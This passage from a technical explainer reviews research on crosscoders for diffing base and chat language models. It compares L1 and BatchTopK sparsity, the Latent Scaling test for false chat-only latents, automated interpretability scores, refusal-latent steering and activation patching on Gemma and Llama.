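The errors could have been specific to one training run, so Minder and colleagues repeated the test on the Gemma crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues. They found a similar overlap with shared latents to that in their own crosscoder. Of the 265 chat-only latents, 17.7% (about 47) fell within the range covering the middle 95% of shared latents, and only 1.1% (about three) fell within the middle 50%.

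The error ratios were even higher than in their own crosscoder, which suggests that Complete Shrinkage affected many of the latents. But some chat-only latents clearly differed from the shared ones. The L1 crosscoder finds real differences, but the decoder norms don't show which latents represent them.

Minder and colleagues also trained L1 crosscoders on two pairs of Llama models, one at 1 billion parameters and the other at 8 billion. The crosscoders produced 1,844 and 2,442 chat-only latents, respectively, and Latent Scaling again indicated that many of these labels were false. The problem therefore isn't limited to Gemma, though all of these models are small by current standards.

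### What the test assumes

Latent Scaling checks only for the latent's chat decoder direction, so a latent can pass as chat-specific even if the base model represents the same concept along a different direction.

Overlap with other concepts can cause the opposite mistake. Dividing by the chat factor reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a truly chat-specific latent has a factor of 1 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, and other concepts that point partly in the same direction add 0.5 to both. The ratio becomes 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, which would fail the cutoff for the error ratio but pass the one for the reconstruction ratio. A looser cutoff makes sense for the reconstruction, since it contains the contributions of all the other latents.

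As a check, Minder and colleagues measured how much the scaled latent reduces the squared error in each model. They compared the ratio of these two improvements with $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ and $\nu^{r}$ and found a strong correlation. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because much of the agreement follows from the algebra. At the best value of $\beta$, the relative improvement is

$$\frac{\beta_j^2\, \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}{\sum_i \|y(x_i)\|^2}$$

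The base model's improvement divided by the chat model's equals $\nu^2$ times a factor that depends only on the sizes of the two targets, so the two measures would agree even if the latents meant nothing. The L1 latents with the worst ratios were also harder to interpret, which is better evidence because calculating the ratios doesn't depend on what the latents mean.

The cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.5 are partly arbitrary, because the ratios measure degrees of specificity and nothing in the method determines where a latent becomes specific to one model. For example, the latent for complex ethical questions narrowly passes the error test but fails the reconstruction test with a ratio of 0.59. Minder and colleagues still include it in their table of interpretable chat-specific latents, commenting that its ratios are not particularly low but that it is quite interesting.

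The number of latents that pass each test depends heavily on the cutoff. In the L1 crosscoder, the latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.30 ranks 159th and the one with 0.59 ranks 901st, so raising the cutoff from 0.30 to 0.59 would increase the number that pass more than fivefold. The error test is just as sensitive, with about 54 latents at or below 0.05 and about 404 at or below 0.197.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by the same team, instead selects latents by applying cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.6 to the single overall ratio. With the looser cutoff, both the weak concept at strength 0.3 and the concept that the base model uses in 40% of the contexts would count as strongly chat-specific. However, the overall ratio needs only a latent's activations and one decoder vector, so it also works for an SAE trained on the chat model alone, which has no base reconstruction to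 examine.

One way to avoid a fixed cutoff is to compare each chat-only latent with the shared latents from the same crosscoder, as in the analysis of the Kissane crosscoder. This accounts for how high the ratios of shared latents are for a given pair of models. But someone still has to choose how much overlap to allow, and the difference between 17.7% and 1.1% shows how much that choice matters.

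Whatever the cutoff, Latent Scaling can only sort the latents a crosscoder has already learned. It can remove a false chat-only label, but it can't restore a base vector the penalty deleted or merge a pair into one shared latent. Minder and colleagues therefore also changed how they enforced sparsity, and the chat-only latents in the resulting BatchTopK crosscoder showed almost no sign of either error.

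## BatchTopK crosscoders and the number of chat-only latents

A BatchTopK crosscoder limits how many latents can be active instead of using an L1 penalty. Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced this rule for SAEs in 2024, and Minder and colleagues applied it to the Gemma pair.

### How BatchTopK selects latents

The encoder and decoder work as before. For each batch of $n$ inputs, training computes every latent's activation on every input and gives each activation a score:

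$$v_j(x_i) = f_j(x_i)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The L1 crosscoder penalises this quantity, but BatchTopK uses it only for ranking. BatchTopK keeps the activations with the $n \cdot k$ highest scores in the whole batch and sets the rest to zero.

For example, in a batch of two inputs with $k = 2$, BatchTopK keeps the four activations with the highest scores. If the latents score 20, 12, 9 and 1 on one input and 7, 3, 2 and 0 on the other, it keeps 20, 12, 9 and 7. Three latents are then active on the first input and one on the second. The average is still two per input, but more latents can be active on inputs that need them.

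After training, this rule would be awkward, because whether a latent is active on one input would depend on the other inputs in the batch. Minder and colleagues therefore switch to a fixed threshold $\theta$, and a latent is active whenever its score is above it. To estimate $\theta$, they take the lowest surviving score in each training batch (7 in the example) and average over batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\left[\min \{\, v_j(x_i) : f_j(x_i) \text{ survives} \,\}\right]$$

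About $k$ latents per input then remain active.

A latent that BatchTopK never selects has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal and stays dead. To revive such latents, an auxiliary loss uses only the highest-scoring dead ones, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct what the active latents missed in each model. The remaining error is added to the total loss with a typical weight of 1/32. The only other terms in the loss are the reconstruction errors for the two models.

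### Why weak base vectors survive

Once BatchTopK has kept a latent, a longer base decoder vector costs nothing extra. In the simplified case used earlier, a concept has length 1 in the chat model and length $c$ in the base model, and the latent adds lengths $u$ and $w$ to the two reconstructions. Without the penalty, the loss is

$$(1-u)^2 + (c-w)^2$$

and the minimum is at $u = 1$ and $w = c$, the true lengths. A concept at base strength 0.3, which the L1 penalty had made look chat-only, now keeps its base vector and gets a relative norm difference of 0.85.

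In this idealised case, the decoder norms also agree with Latent Scaling. The error ratio equals $c$ and the relative norm difference is $1 - c/2$, so a norm cutoff of 0.9 and an error-ratio cutoff of 0.2 select the same latents.

BatchTopK can still miss a weak concept altogether. If the concept's latent rarely scores high enough to be kept, the concept ends up in the reconstruction errors of both models. This leaves a gap in the dictionary but doesn't create a false chat-only label.

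This argument also applies to methods that don't rank latents over a batch. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* suggests that any method that directly limits the number of active latents would probably work about as well. It names TopK, which keeps the $k$ strongest latents on each input, and JumpReLU, which gives each latent a learned threshold.

### Why a pair of latents costs more

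BatchTopK discourages Latent Decoupling because it limits the number of active latents. Suppose again that a concept fires with strength 10 in both models. A shared latent scores 20 and takes up one of the $n \cdot k$ places. A chat latent and a base latent that together represent the same concept take up two places and score only 10 each, so they are also less likely to be selected. The L1 loss was the same for both solutions, but under BatchTopK the shared latent leaves a place free for another concept.

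The same holds for the example about declining requests, where the two models use a concept in partly different contexts. With a pair of latents, both must be active whenever both models use the concept, so BatchTopK favours three separate latents (shared, chat-only and base-only).

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the three-latent solution needs more of the dictionary's limited capacity, since it uses one more entry than the pair. Which solution gives the lower error should depend on how often the two models use the concept at the same time. If they do so on only one token in 10,000, then with $k = 100$ the pair wastes one of the million latent activations allowed over those tokens. Using the spare entry for another concept could easily reduce the error by more than the wasted activation adds. BatchTopK is therefore probably least effective at preventing falsely exclusive latents for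 rare concepts that the two models use in only partly overlapping contexts.

A shortage of dictionary entries can also cause a crosscoder to merge all uses of a concept into one latent. For example, a latent may fire whenever the chat model uses a concept, while the base model uses it in only 40% of those cases. The base vector that minimises the squared error is then 40% as long as the chat vector, which gives a relative norm difference of 0.8. The latent counts as neither chat-only nor shared, and its score doesn't show whether the concept is weaker in the base model or appears there less often.

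### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained their L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the same text and on activations from the same layer, number 13 of 26. Both dictionaries had 73,728 latents. They also chose the settings so that about 100 latents would be active per token in each. The table shows how the latents divide by relative norm difference and how much variance the reconstructions explain on held-out text:

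| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| All other latents | 15,546 | 11,216 |
| Variance explained, base model | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Variance explained, chat model | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Variance explained, both together | 84.4% | 87.6% |

The share of chat-only latents fell from 4.3% to 0.2%. Reconstruction improved at the same time, as the unexplained variance fell by about a fifth.

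The remaining labels are much more reliable. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of the chat-only latents don't overlap with those of shared latents, and their error ratios are close to zero. The ranks that Minder and colleagues list for individual latents give a lower bound on how many pass both tests. One latent has an error ratio of −0.10 and ranks 128th of 134 by absolute value, and another has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43 and ranks 131st, so at least 125 of the 134 (93%) pass both. In the L1 crosscoder, the same kind of estimate gave no more than about 13%.

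They also searched the BatchTopK crosscoder for decoupled pairs like the 109 in the L1 crosscoder. They compared the chat-only latents with every latent whose relative norm difference was below 0.6 and found none. At the L1 crosscoder's rate, the 134 chat-only latents would have produced only four or five pairs, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

The number of base-only latents fell from 1,437 to 5, for reasons that are less clear. The chat model's larger activations may explain some of the fall, since they shift all the scores towards the chat end. Minder and colleagues concentrated on chat-only latents and list the base-only and shared ones as relatively unexplored. The fall could mean that nearly all the base-only labels were false, or that BatchTopK hides concepts that fine-tuning did suppress.

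Latents labeled "shared" are also less likely to have closely aligned decoder vectors in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 61% of its shared latents, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. BatchTopK therefore has fewer closely aligned latents (roughly 38,000, compared with 48,000), even though it labels more latents as shared. About 24,000 of its shared latents have decoder vectors with similar lengths in the two models but noticeably different directions. Some of the changes from fine-tuning could be in these latents, and a score based only on length can't detect them.

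### Fewer chat-only latents, but "more" chat-specific ones

Minder and colleagues write in their abstract that the BatchTopK crosscoder finds "more genuinely chat-specific" concepts, even though the number of chat-only latents drops from 3,176 to 134. Both can be true because the two numbers describe different sets of latents.

For the second claim, Minder and colleagues ranked all BatchTopK latents by relative norm difference and, instead of applying the usual cutoff, took the top 3,176 to match the size of the L1 crosscoder's set. They then counted how many latents in each set had both Latent Scaling ratios below a given value. The BatchTopK set had more at every value. But only 134 of its 3,176 latents, about 4%, are chat-only. The other 3,042 have base vectors more than a fifth as long as their chat vectors. Under their definition, a chat-specific latent must first be chat-only, so none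 of those 3,042 can qualify.

They also give these counts:

| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

The last BatchTopK number is larger than 3,176, so these counts must include latents from outside the matched set. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the L1 crosscoder, whose counts appear to cover only its chat-only latents. The difference at the strictest value is probably too large for this mismatch to explain.

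Only about 50 of the 301 BatchTopK latents in the first row can be chat-only, because the latent with a reconstruction ratio of 0.20 ranks 51st among the 134. The other 250 or so are outside the norm cutoff, as are at least 845 of the 979 latents in the second row.

Whether the BatchTopK or L1 crosscoder has more real chat-only latents depends on how strict the test is. With both ratios below 0.2, BatchTopK has about 50 and L1 has 13. With both below 0.4, L1 has 201, while BatchTopK can't have more than 134. But those 201 are only 6% of L1's chat-only latents. For BatchTopK, the listed ranks imply that at least 119 of the 134 pass the 0.4 cutoff, or 89%, so a chat-only latent picked at random is far more likely to reflect a real difference than one from L1.

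In total, 250 latents have ratios below 0.2 even though their base vectors are more than a fifth as long as their chat vectors. This would be impossible in the idealised case above, and the likely reason is that each latent's two vectors point in different directions. Latent Scaling measures only the chat direction, so a latent with two equally long, perpendicular vectors could have a ratio of 0 and a relative norm difference of 0.5. The chat direction would be missing from the base activations, but the latent would still contribute something to the base model, perhaps the same concept along another direction. The evidence therefore doesn't show that all of these latents are new concepts.

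The norm score is still useful for ranking BatchTopK latents. The strength of its correlation was 0.87 with the error ratio and 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio. With BatchTopK, unlike with L1, it therefore makes sense to look for more candidates below the 0.9 cutoff and check them with Latent Scaling.

### Llama models and narrower fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. Two pairs are base and chat versions of Llama, one pair at 1 billion parameters and one at 8 billion. The other two involve narrower fine-tuning. One is Gemma's chat model and Meditron3-Gemma2-2B, a version trained on medical text. The other is a small Qwen model, which already reasons step by step, and a version that Nvidia trained further by reinforcement learning, rewarding successful answers.

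The table below shows how many latents each crosscoder labels as exclusive to the fine-tuned model ("fine-tuned-only") and how many of those labels are false. A label counts as false here if the latent's ratio is above 0.6, which is a looser standard than the usual two tests.

| Model pair | L1: false labels | BatchTopK: false labels | Both ratios below 0.2: L1, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (1%) | 13, 301 |
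| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) | 24, 137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) | 234, 382 |
| Gemma chat and medical version | 235 of 246 (96%) | 0 of 0 | 7, 13 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more training | 58 of 59 (98%) | 0 of 0 | 0, 0 |

On both Llama pairs, BatchTopK again produced far fewer chat-only latents than L1, and a much smaller share of them were false. It also reconstructed activations better. On the 1B pair, it explained 81.5% of the variance with 100 latents active per token, compared with 76.5% for the L1 crosscoder with 110. On the 8B pair, the figures were 81.5% and 76.6%, with about 200 latents active per token in each.

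BatchTopK still produces some false chat-only labels, about one in eight on the 8B pair. Its lead in latents with both ratios below 0.2 was also much smaller on that pair, at 1.6 to 1 compared with 23 to 1 on Gemma. The smaller lead can't be attributed to model size, because Minder and colleagues used a different $k$ for the 8B pair and measured its ratios on only 10 million tokens, compared with 50 million for Gemma.

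The Llama experiments also handle the chat template differently. The base and chat versions of Llama represent some template tokens very differently, so the team replaced several of them with ordinary tokens, such as line breaks. Many of Gemma's chat-only latents depend on the template, so these replacements may be one reason the Llama counts are as low as 17 and 97.

In the two narrower cases, the BatchTopK crosscoders labelled no latents as fine-tuned-only, so the 0.0% false-label rate that Minder and colleagues report is zero out of zero. Perhaps there were none to find, as both pairs began with a model that could already act as an assistant or reason step by step. On the medical pair, however, 13 latents had both ratios below 0.2, so at least a few directions seem specific to the medical version even though the decoder norms don't show it.

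Kassem and colleagues give a reason to expect such misses. They chose BatchTopK over L1 because of the results from Minder's team, but they argue that BatchTopK creates its own bias when fine-tuning is narrow. The changes from such fine-tuning are rare and barely affect the reconstruction error, so common shared latents take nearly all of the $k$ places. If they are right, a count of zero is weak evidence that the fine-tuned model has learned nothing new.

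The table's numbers are also approximate. For the L1 crosscoder on the medical pair, 235 of the 246 labels are false, which leaves 11 latents with a ratio of 0.6 or less. But the same source reports 35 latents with both ratios below 0.6, so the two columns must use different ratios or different sets of latents.

### Scoring rules, starting norms and annealing

In an L1 crosscoder, it matters a great deal whether the penalty adds the two decoder norms or uses the length of the joined vector. Minder and colleagues tried the joined norm in the BatchTopK score too:

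$$v'_j(x_i) = f_j(x_i)\,\sqrt{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$$

It did not yield more chat-specific latents. The choice of norm should matter less in BatchTopK crosscoders because the score only determines which latents stay active and doesn't shrink their decoder vectors. It still affects which latents are selected, because the joined norm gives shared latents a smaller advantage over exclusive ones. Minder's team also tried selecting the top latents separately for each model, which produced more chat-only latents but no more chat-specific ones.

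Training is more sensitive to the initial norm of the encoder and decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues used an initial norm of 0.05 for the L1 crosscoder on Gemma and 1.0 for the BatchTopK crosscoder. On Llama 3.1 8B, they had to lower the BatchTopK value to 0.3. They call these choices crucial for convergence and recommend tuning them for each new crosscoder.

This sensitivity may be partly because the decoder starts as a copy of the encoder. Doubling the initial norm doubles both a latent's activation (apart from its offset) and the length of its decoder vector, so the latent adds a vector four times as long. With an initial norm of 0.3, the vector each active latent adds at the start of training is therefore about one eleventh as long as with a norm of 1.0.

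Every latent also starts with the same weights for both models, so its relative norm difference is initially exactly 0.5. A latent can become exclusive to one model only if training moves it away from 0.5, and under BatchTopK, training does this only as far as it improves reconstruction.

For Llama 3.1 8B, Minder's team also lowered $k$ from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 training steps, which they recommend to prevent dead latents. A high initial $k$ keeps many more latents active, so training can improve them before $k$ falls.

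Minder and colleagues describe these settings as ways to make training work and leave open how dictionary size and sparsity would affect their findings. Both could matter, given the argument about places and entries. With a larger $k$, wasting a place matters less, which should weaken the pressure against decoupled pairs, and a larger dictionary leaves more room for three separate latents. The Llama results don't settle this, since the false-label rates were almost the same with $k = 100$ and $k = 200$. The count of 134 chat-only latents comes from one set of training choices, so it isn't a measurement of how many concepts chat-tuning added to Gemma.

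### Use by other groups in 2026

Several groups adopted BatchTopK or a similar rule in 2026, but the direct comparison with L1 still seems to come only from Minder's team. Sinha and colleagues kept the top 400 latents, four times as many as in the Gemma crosscoder, and trained on only the final token of each prompt, so their counts can't be used to confirm or contradict the earlier ones.

Chaudhari and colleagues used a BatchTopK crosscoder, with some latents forced to be shared, to compare two small networks trained separately from scratch. One was an ordinary dense network and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. With a loose cutoff, they counted 3,226 latents exclusive to the dense network, 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared. The scores did not form the three clear groups seen in L1 crosscoders. This fits the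 view that the L1 penalty sharpens those groups, but the two networks were so unlike a base and chat pair that other explanations are possible.

They had first trained a standard crosscoder on the same networks. It labelled many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular, so they concluded that it overestimates how much the networks have in common. The perpendicular vectors don't necessarily show this. Nothing in separate training makes two networks use the same direction for the same concept, so perpendicular vectors would be expected even for a perfectly shared concept. In a base and chat pair, where one model began as a copy of the other, a large change in direction is stronger evidence that a latent isn't shared.

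*Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result. It compares Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. In a standard top-k crosscoder with 8,192 latents, the 819 that leaned most towards the tool-using model by decoder norm did not form a separate group in a map of decoder directions. Only about 16% of their nearest neighbours were also among the 819, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

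This is weak evidence against using decoder norms outside the L1 design. Shportko and colleagues labelled a fixed 10% of the dictionary as leaning towards the tool-using model, however small the difference in norms. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, only 0.2% of latents were chat-only, so a 10% group there would consist almost entirely of latents that aren't chat-only. Latents specific to one model also don't have to point in similar directions, since they can represent unrelated concepts. Finally, Shportko and colleagues' crosscoder was trained with an L1 penalty on activations alongside the top-k rule, so it was still under some of the pressure that BatchTopK is meant to remove.

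## What chat-only latents represent and whether they affect behaviour

A latent that passes Latent Scaling can still be useless for auditing a chat model. It might fire on texts with no identifiable pattern, or it might represent a clear concept but have no effect on what the model writes. Minder and colleagues checked for both problems in their two Gemma crosscoders.

### How the detection score works

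Reading examples by hand takes too long for thousands of latents, so Minder and colleagues adapted a method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). One language model, the explainer, receives texts that make a latent fire and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict which texts in a new set make the latent fire. The detection score measures how well it does this.

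The new texts have to include some on which the latent doesn't activate. Otherwise, a description as vague as "text in English" could get a perfect score. Paulo and colleagues note that a typical SAE latent activates on less than 0.01% of contexts, so a good description mostly has to rule texts out.

Random silent texts make the test too easy. If a latent fires on requests for a summary, a random text might be a football report, which even a vague description such as "something about summaries" would exclude. Minder and colleagues therefore used hard negatives, which are silent texts that resemble the ones on which the latent fires. To find them, they joined a latent's activating examples into one string and used a small embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors, to pick the most similar silent passages. The scorer might then have to distinguish a request for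 a summary from a passage that merely mentions one. Because this test is harder, its scores aren't comparable with those from papers that use random negatives.

They also sampled weak, medium and strong activations. They gave the explainer, Llama 3.3 70B, ten examples from each third of a latent's activations and gave the scorer ten new ones from each third. Paulo and colleagues had found that descriptions based only on the strongest examples tend to be too narrow and fit weaker activations badly.

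The score is still a rough guide. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 between detection scores and human ratings across 81 descriptions. The scorer judges whole texts, so a description can score well without identifying the token on which the latent fires. The score also doesn't measure a latent's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe an SAE latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple pattern. Its detection score was only 0.6. Some chat-only latents may be like this, since chat-tuning changes how a model replies as well as what it detects.

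### Interpretability under the two sparsity methods

Minder and colleagues scored the two matched sets of 3,176 latents they had already compared with Latent Scaling. One set contains the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, and the other contains the top BatchTopK latents by relative norm difference. They ranked the latents within each set by error ratio and by reconstruction ratio, added the two ranks, and grouped the latents by the total.

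In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the lowest ratios had clearly higher detection scores, and the latents most affected by Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling had the lowest scores. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, scores were about the same across the ranking. The least affected L1 latents were about as interpretable as the BatchTopK latents.

It isn't obvious why the two artefacts should make latents harder to describe. In the earlier example of Latent Decoupling, the chat latent still represents declining a request and only its "chat-only" label is wrong, so a scorer should have no trouble with it. Firing frequency might explain the pattern better. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with high error ratios also tend to fire more often, and a latent that fires in many contexts may be harder to summarise. The BatchTopK crosscoder shows neither the link with frequency nor the fall in scores.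 This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because Minder and colleagues didn't compare latents that fire equally often.

The level scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder are also weak evidence about its chat-only latents, because only 134 of the 3,176 latents in that set are chat-only. The evidence about those 134 comes mostly from inspecting them, and Minder and colleagues describe them as highly interpretable.

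Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest also using the detection score as a filter. In their tests on synthetic data, where they knew the true concepts, two kinds of latents were wrongly listed as exclusive. Some matched no concept, and Jiralerspong and Bricken expect such latents to have low detection scores in real models. Others matched a concept that both models shared. The detection score can't filter these out, because a shared concept can be easy to describe, so a test such as Latent Scaling is still needed.

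### Examples from the BatchTopK crosscoder

Minder and colleagues interpreted individual latents by collecting texts from five ranges of activation strength, guessing what each latent represented, and testing the guess on prompts they wrote themselves. They list fifteen selected examples from the 134 chat-only latents, but the handwritten prompts make the interpretations more convincing than a list of top activations would.

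One latent seems to track whether a question needs information the model can't have, rather than the question's topic. Its activation is 46.4 when a user asks how the Giants played yesterday, but zero when the user asks who the Giants are. Similarly, it is 52.4 when the user asks for the current gold price and zero when the user asks what determines that price.

Another latent responds to requests for a summary. Its activation reaches 100.6 when the user asks the model to summarise a passage but only 16.7 when the user asks for a critique of the same passage. A third responds to requests for detail. Its activation is 82.2 when the user asks for a detailed apple cake recipe, 19.9 for a "super short" one and zero for a recipe in one sentence.

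Two latents fire when the user's message contains false information. Another fires when the user asks the model personal questions about its experiences, emotions and preferences, most strongly when the questions concern Gemma itself. Others respond to jokes, requests that leave out necessary information, and requests to rewrite something.

Several latents concern refusal, and they respond to different triggers. The table gives each latent's highest activation on four test prompts:

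| What the latent seems to represent | How to build a bomb | Why men are "so evil" | Dislike of French people | Whether sex should hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Stereotypes about groups of people | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| Sensitive topics in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

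(In their list of latents, Minder and colleagues swap the descriptions of the two middle rows, but the activations show which is which.) The last prompt is a reasonable health question, and only the general latent responds to it.

A fifth refusal latent fires after the model has refused. Its activation reaches 44.8 after the model declines to say something offensive about Swiss people, and 29.1 in a made-up conversation where the user asks where Paris is and the assistant apologises and says it can't answer. That question is harmless, so the latent seems to detect the refusal itself, whatever the reason.

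The L1 crosscoder represents some of the same concepts, which is reassuring because the two dictionaries were trained differently. Of the five L1 latents that Minder and colleagues describe, one fires on requests beyond the model's knowledge and another on questions about Gemma and its opinions. However, these two rank only 2,598th and 2,686th among the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents by relative norm difference.

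### Steering with refusal latents

To test whether the refusal latents influence the chat model, Minder and colleagues used two of them to steer its response to a harmless question about making cheese. They changed only the activations on the user's message.

With the latent for harmful instructions, the model said it couldn't explain how to make cheese at home and mentioned the need for special knowledge and safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes, it warned that stereotypes about the topic were harmful. The two latents therefore have different effects that match their descriptions, but in both cases the model went on to talk about making cheese.

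The result for stereotypes is the weaker of the two. The latent for harmful instructions worked at its highest observed activation, but the one for stereotypes needed five times its own for the best effect. Steering at that strength shows how the direction can affect the model, but gives less evidence about its effect in ordinary use.

Kassem and colleagues tested crosscoders on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known, narrow change. They counted a model as solved only if the crosscoder contained a latent whose role they could confirm both by steering and by looking at its strongest activations. A BatchTopK crosscoder solved five of the ten models with $k = 200$ and four with $k = 400$. Chat-tuning changes a model much more broadly than this kind of fine-tuning, so a design that finds good latents for Gemma's chat model may not find a narrow change.

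### New concepts or the chat format?

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of chat-only latents fire mainly on chat template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations on these tokens. In both crosscoders, most of the chat-only latents with low Latent Scaling ratios, which look most specific to the chat model, also fire mainly on the template.

This could make a latent look newer than it is. Suppose the base model represents a request for a summary at the word "summarise". The chat model does the same but also copies this information to the marker at the end of the user's turn. A latent that fires on the marker would pass Latent Scaling, because the base model's activation *at that token* doesn't contain the direction. Latent Scaling gives no weight to tokens where the latent is inactive, so it would miss the same direction a few words earlier. Fine-tuning would have changed where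 the model stores a concept it already had.

However, these latents do more than recognise the format. The summary latent responds six times as strongly when the user asks for a summary as when the user asks for a critique, even though the template is the same. About half of its activations are on template tokens. The chat model seems to use these tokens to gather information about the request. Minder and colleagues cite similar findings by Leong and colleagues (2025), who reported that refusal relies on information collected in the template tokens. This change in how the model uses the template is important for an auditor even if none of the concepts involved is new.

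Other latents depend much less on the template. Only 16% of one false-information latent's activations fall on template tokens, compared with about 27% for the latents for personal questions and harmful instructions. The second false-information latent has a similar meaning, but 48% of its activations fall on template tokens. It also has the highest relative norm difference of all 134 latents. Perhaps the first detects the error in the user's message and the second carries the result to the point where the reply begins, though nobody has traced such a connection.

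For latents that fire mainly on the chat template, "chat-specific" is best understood as applying only to that position in the text. Showing that the concept itself is new would require looking for its direction elsewhere in the base model's activations, starting with the words of the user's message. This is less of a concern for latents that fire mostly on ordinary words.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes an experiment that gives another reason for caution about the latents that concern the model itself. The team replaced the layers of Gemma's base model one after another with those of the chat model and asked the hybrids who had trained them. With few layers replaced, they answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". They mentioned Gemma and Google only once the replacements reached layers 20 to 25. The team guesses that the chat layers had represented being a chatbot, and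 the remaining base layers turned this into the chatbot familiar from their training data. If so, the base model's later layers could already use that representation, so chat-tuning probably did not have to create the concept of "being a chatbot" from nothing.

### Patching base activations with crosscoder latents

Steering shows that one latent can change a reply, but not how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents explain together. Minder and colleagues measured this on 512 conversations with replies written by the Gemma chat model. The experiment has four steps:

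1. Run both models on the same conversation and collect their activations at layer 13. The crosscoder then gives the activation $f_j(x)$ of every latent at every token.
2. Choose a set of latents, $S$. In the base model's activation, replace what these latents contribute to the base model with what they contribute to the chat model:

$$h_S(x) = h^{\text{base}}(x) + \sum_{j \in S} f_j(x)\left(d_j^{\text{chat}} - d_j^{\text{base}}\right)$$

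3. Put the result into the chat model in place of its own activation at layer 13, and run the chat model's remaining layers.
4. Compare the resulting predictions for the next token with those of the unmodified chat model.

If a latent's base vector is zero, the second step adds its chat vector. If its two vectors are identical, the step changes nothing. A latent can therefore contribute to the result only through a difference between its decoder vectors.

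The fourth step uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The starting point is the divergence with no latents replaced, $D_{\varnothing}$, where the chat model's later layers receive plain base activations. If replacing the set $S$ lowers the divergence to $D_S$, it closes this share of the gap:

$$1 - \frac{D_S}{D_{\varnothing}}$$

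The later layers always come from the chat model, so the gap leaves out some of what chat-tuning changed. The patched model also only predicts each next token of an existing reply, and never generates its own.

Minder and colleagues report results for full responses and for the second to tenth tokens of each response. The opening tokens matter because they often determine whether the reply will be, for example, an answer or a refusal. The researchers left out the first token because, in another version of the experiment, the model received the true chat activations at the template tokens. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last template token, so in that version its prediction would automatically have been correct. They concluded from these experiments and the latents' activations that template tokens play a crucial role in chat behaviour.

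Replacing every latent in the dictionary closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the nine early tokens. These are the largest shares the crosscoder's latents can close by this method, so a substantial part of the difference remains unexplained even at the start of the reply.

### Which latents matter most

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the latents that look most chat-specific have the largest effect. They split each of the same two sets of 3,176 latents into a top and bottom half and patched each half separately.

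For BatchTopK, ranking latents by relative norm difference worked well. The top half closed 50% of the early gap, compared with only 6% for the bottom half. The top half contains 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary, but it had nearly two thirds of the effect of replacing everything.

For the L1 crosscoder, the same score did not identify the important latents, but Latent Scaling, using the sum of the two ranks, did. The comparison between the two crosscoders is a little uneven, because all 3,176 L1 latents score between 0.9 and 1, while the BatchTopK set covers a wider range. Still, the success of Latent Scaling shows that the L1 latents differ in importance and that their decoder norms don't reflect this.

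The halves contain equal numbers of latents, but the latents in one half may fire more often, which would give them more chances to change the output. This could explain part of the BatchTopK result, since Minder and colleagues observed that model-specific latents often fire more than shared ones. It is much less likely to explain the L1 result, because the latents with low ratios there tend to fire less often and still had the larger effect. The L1 experiment is therefore good evidence that Latent Scaling identifies latents that matter for behaviour.

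The L1 results were similar on about 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, with smaller statistical uncertainty. Other chatbots wrote the replies in that dataset, so the text was less typical of Gemma.

The 134 chat-only latents make up only about a twelfth of the top half, so the 50% can't be credited to them. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* reports a narrower test, which patched only latents with an overall Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6. For the crosscoder, patching these latents closed only about 10% to 20% of the gap. The clearly chat-specific latents therefore affect behaviour, but most of the difference between the models must come from elsewhere.

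### What the reconstruction leaves out

Some of it comes from the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. The difference between the two models' activations splits exactly into two parts:

$$h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}} = \left(\hat h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\right) + \left(\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\right)$$

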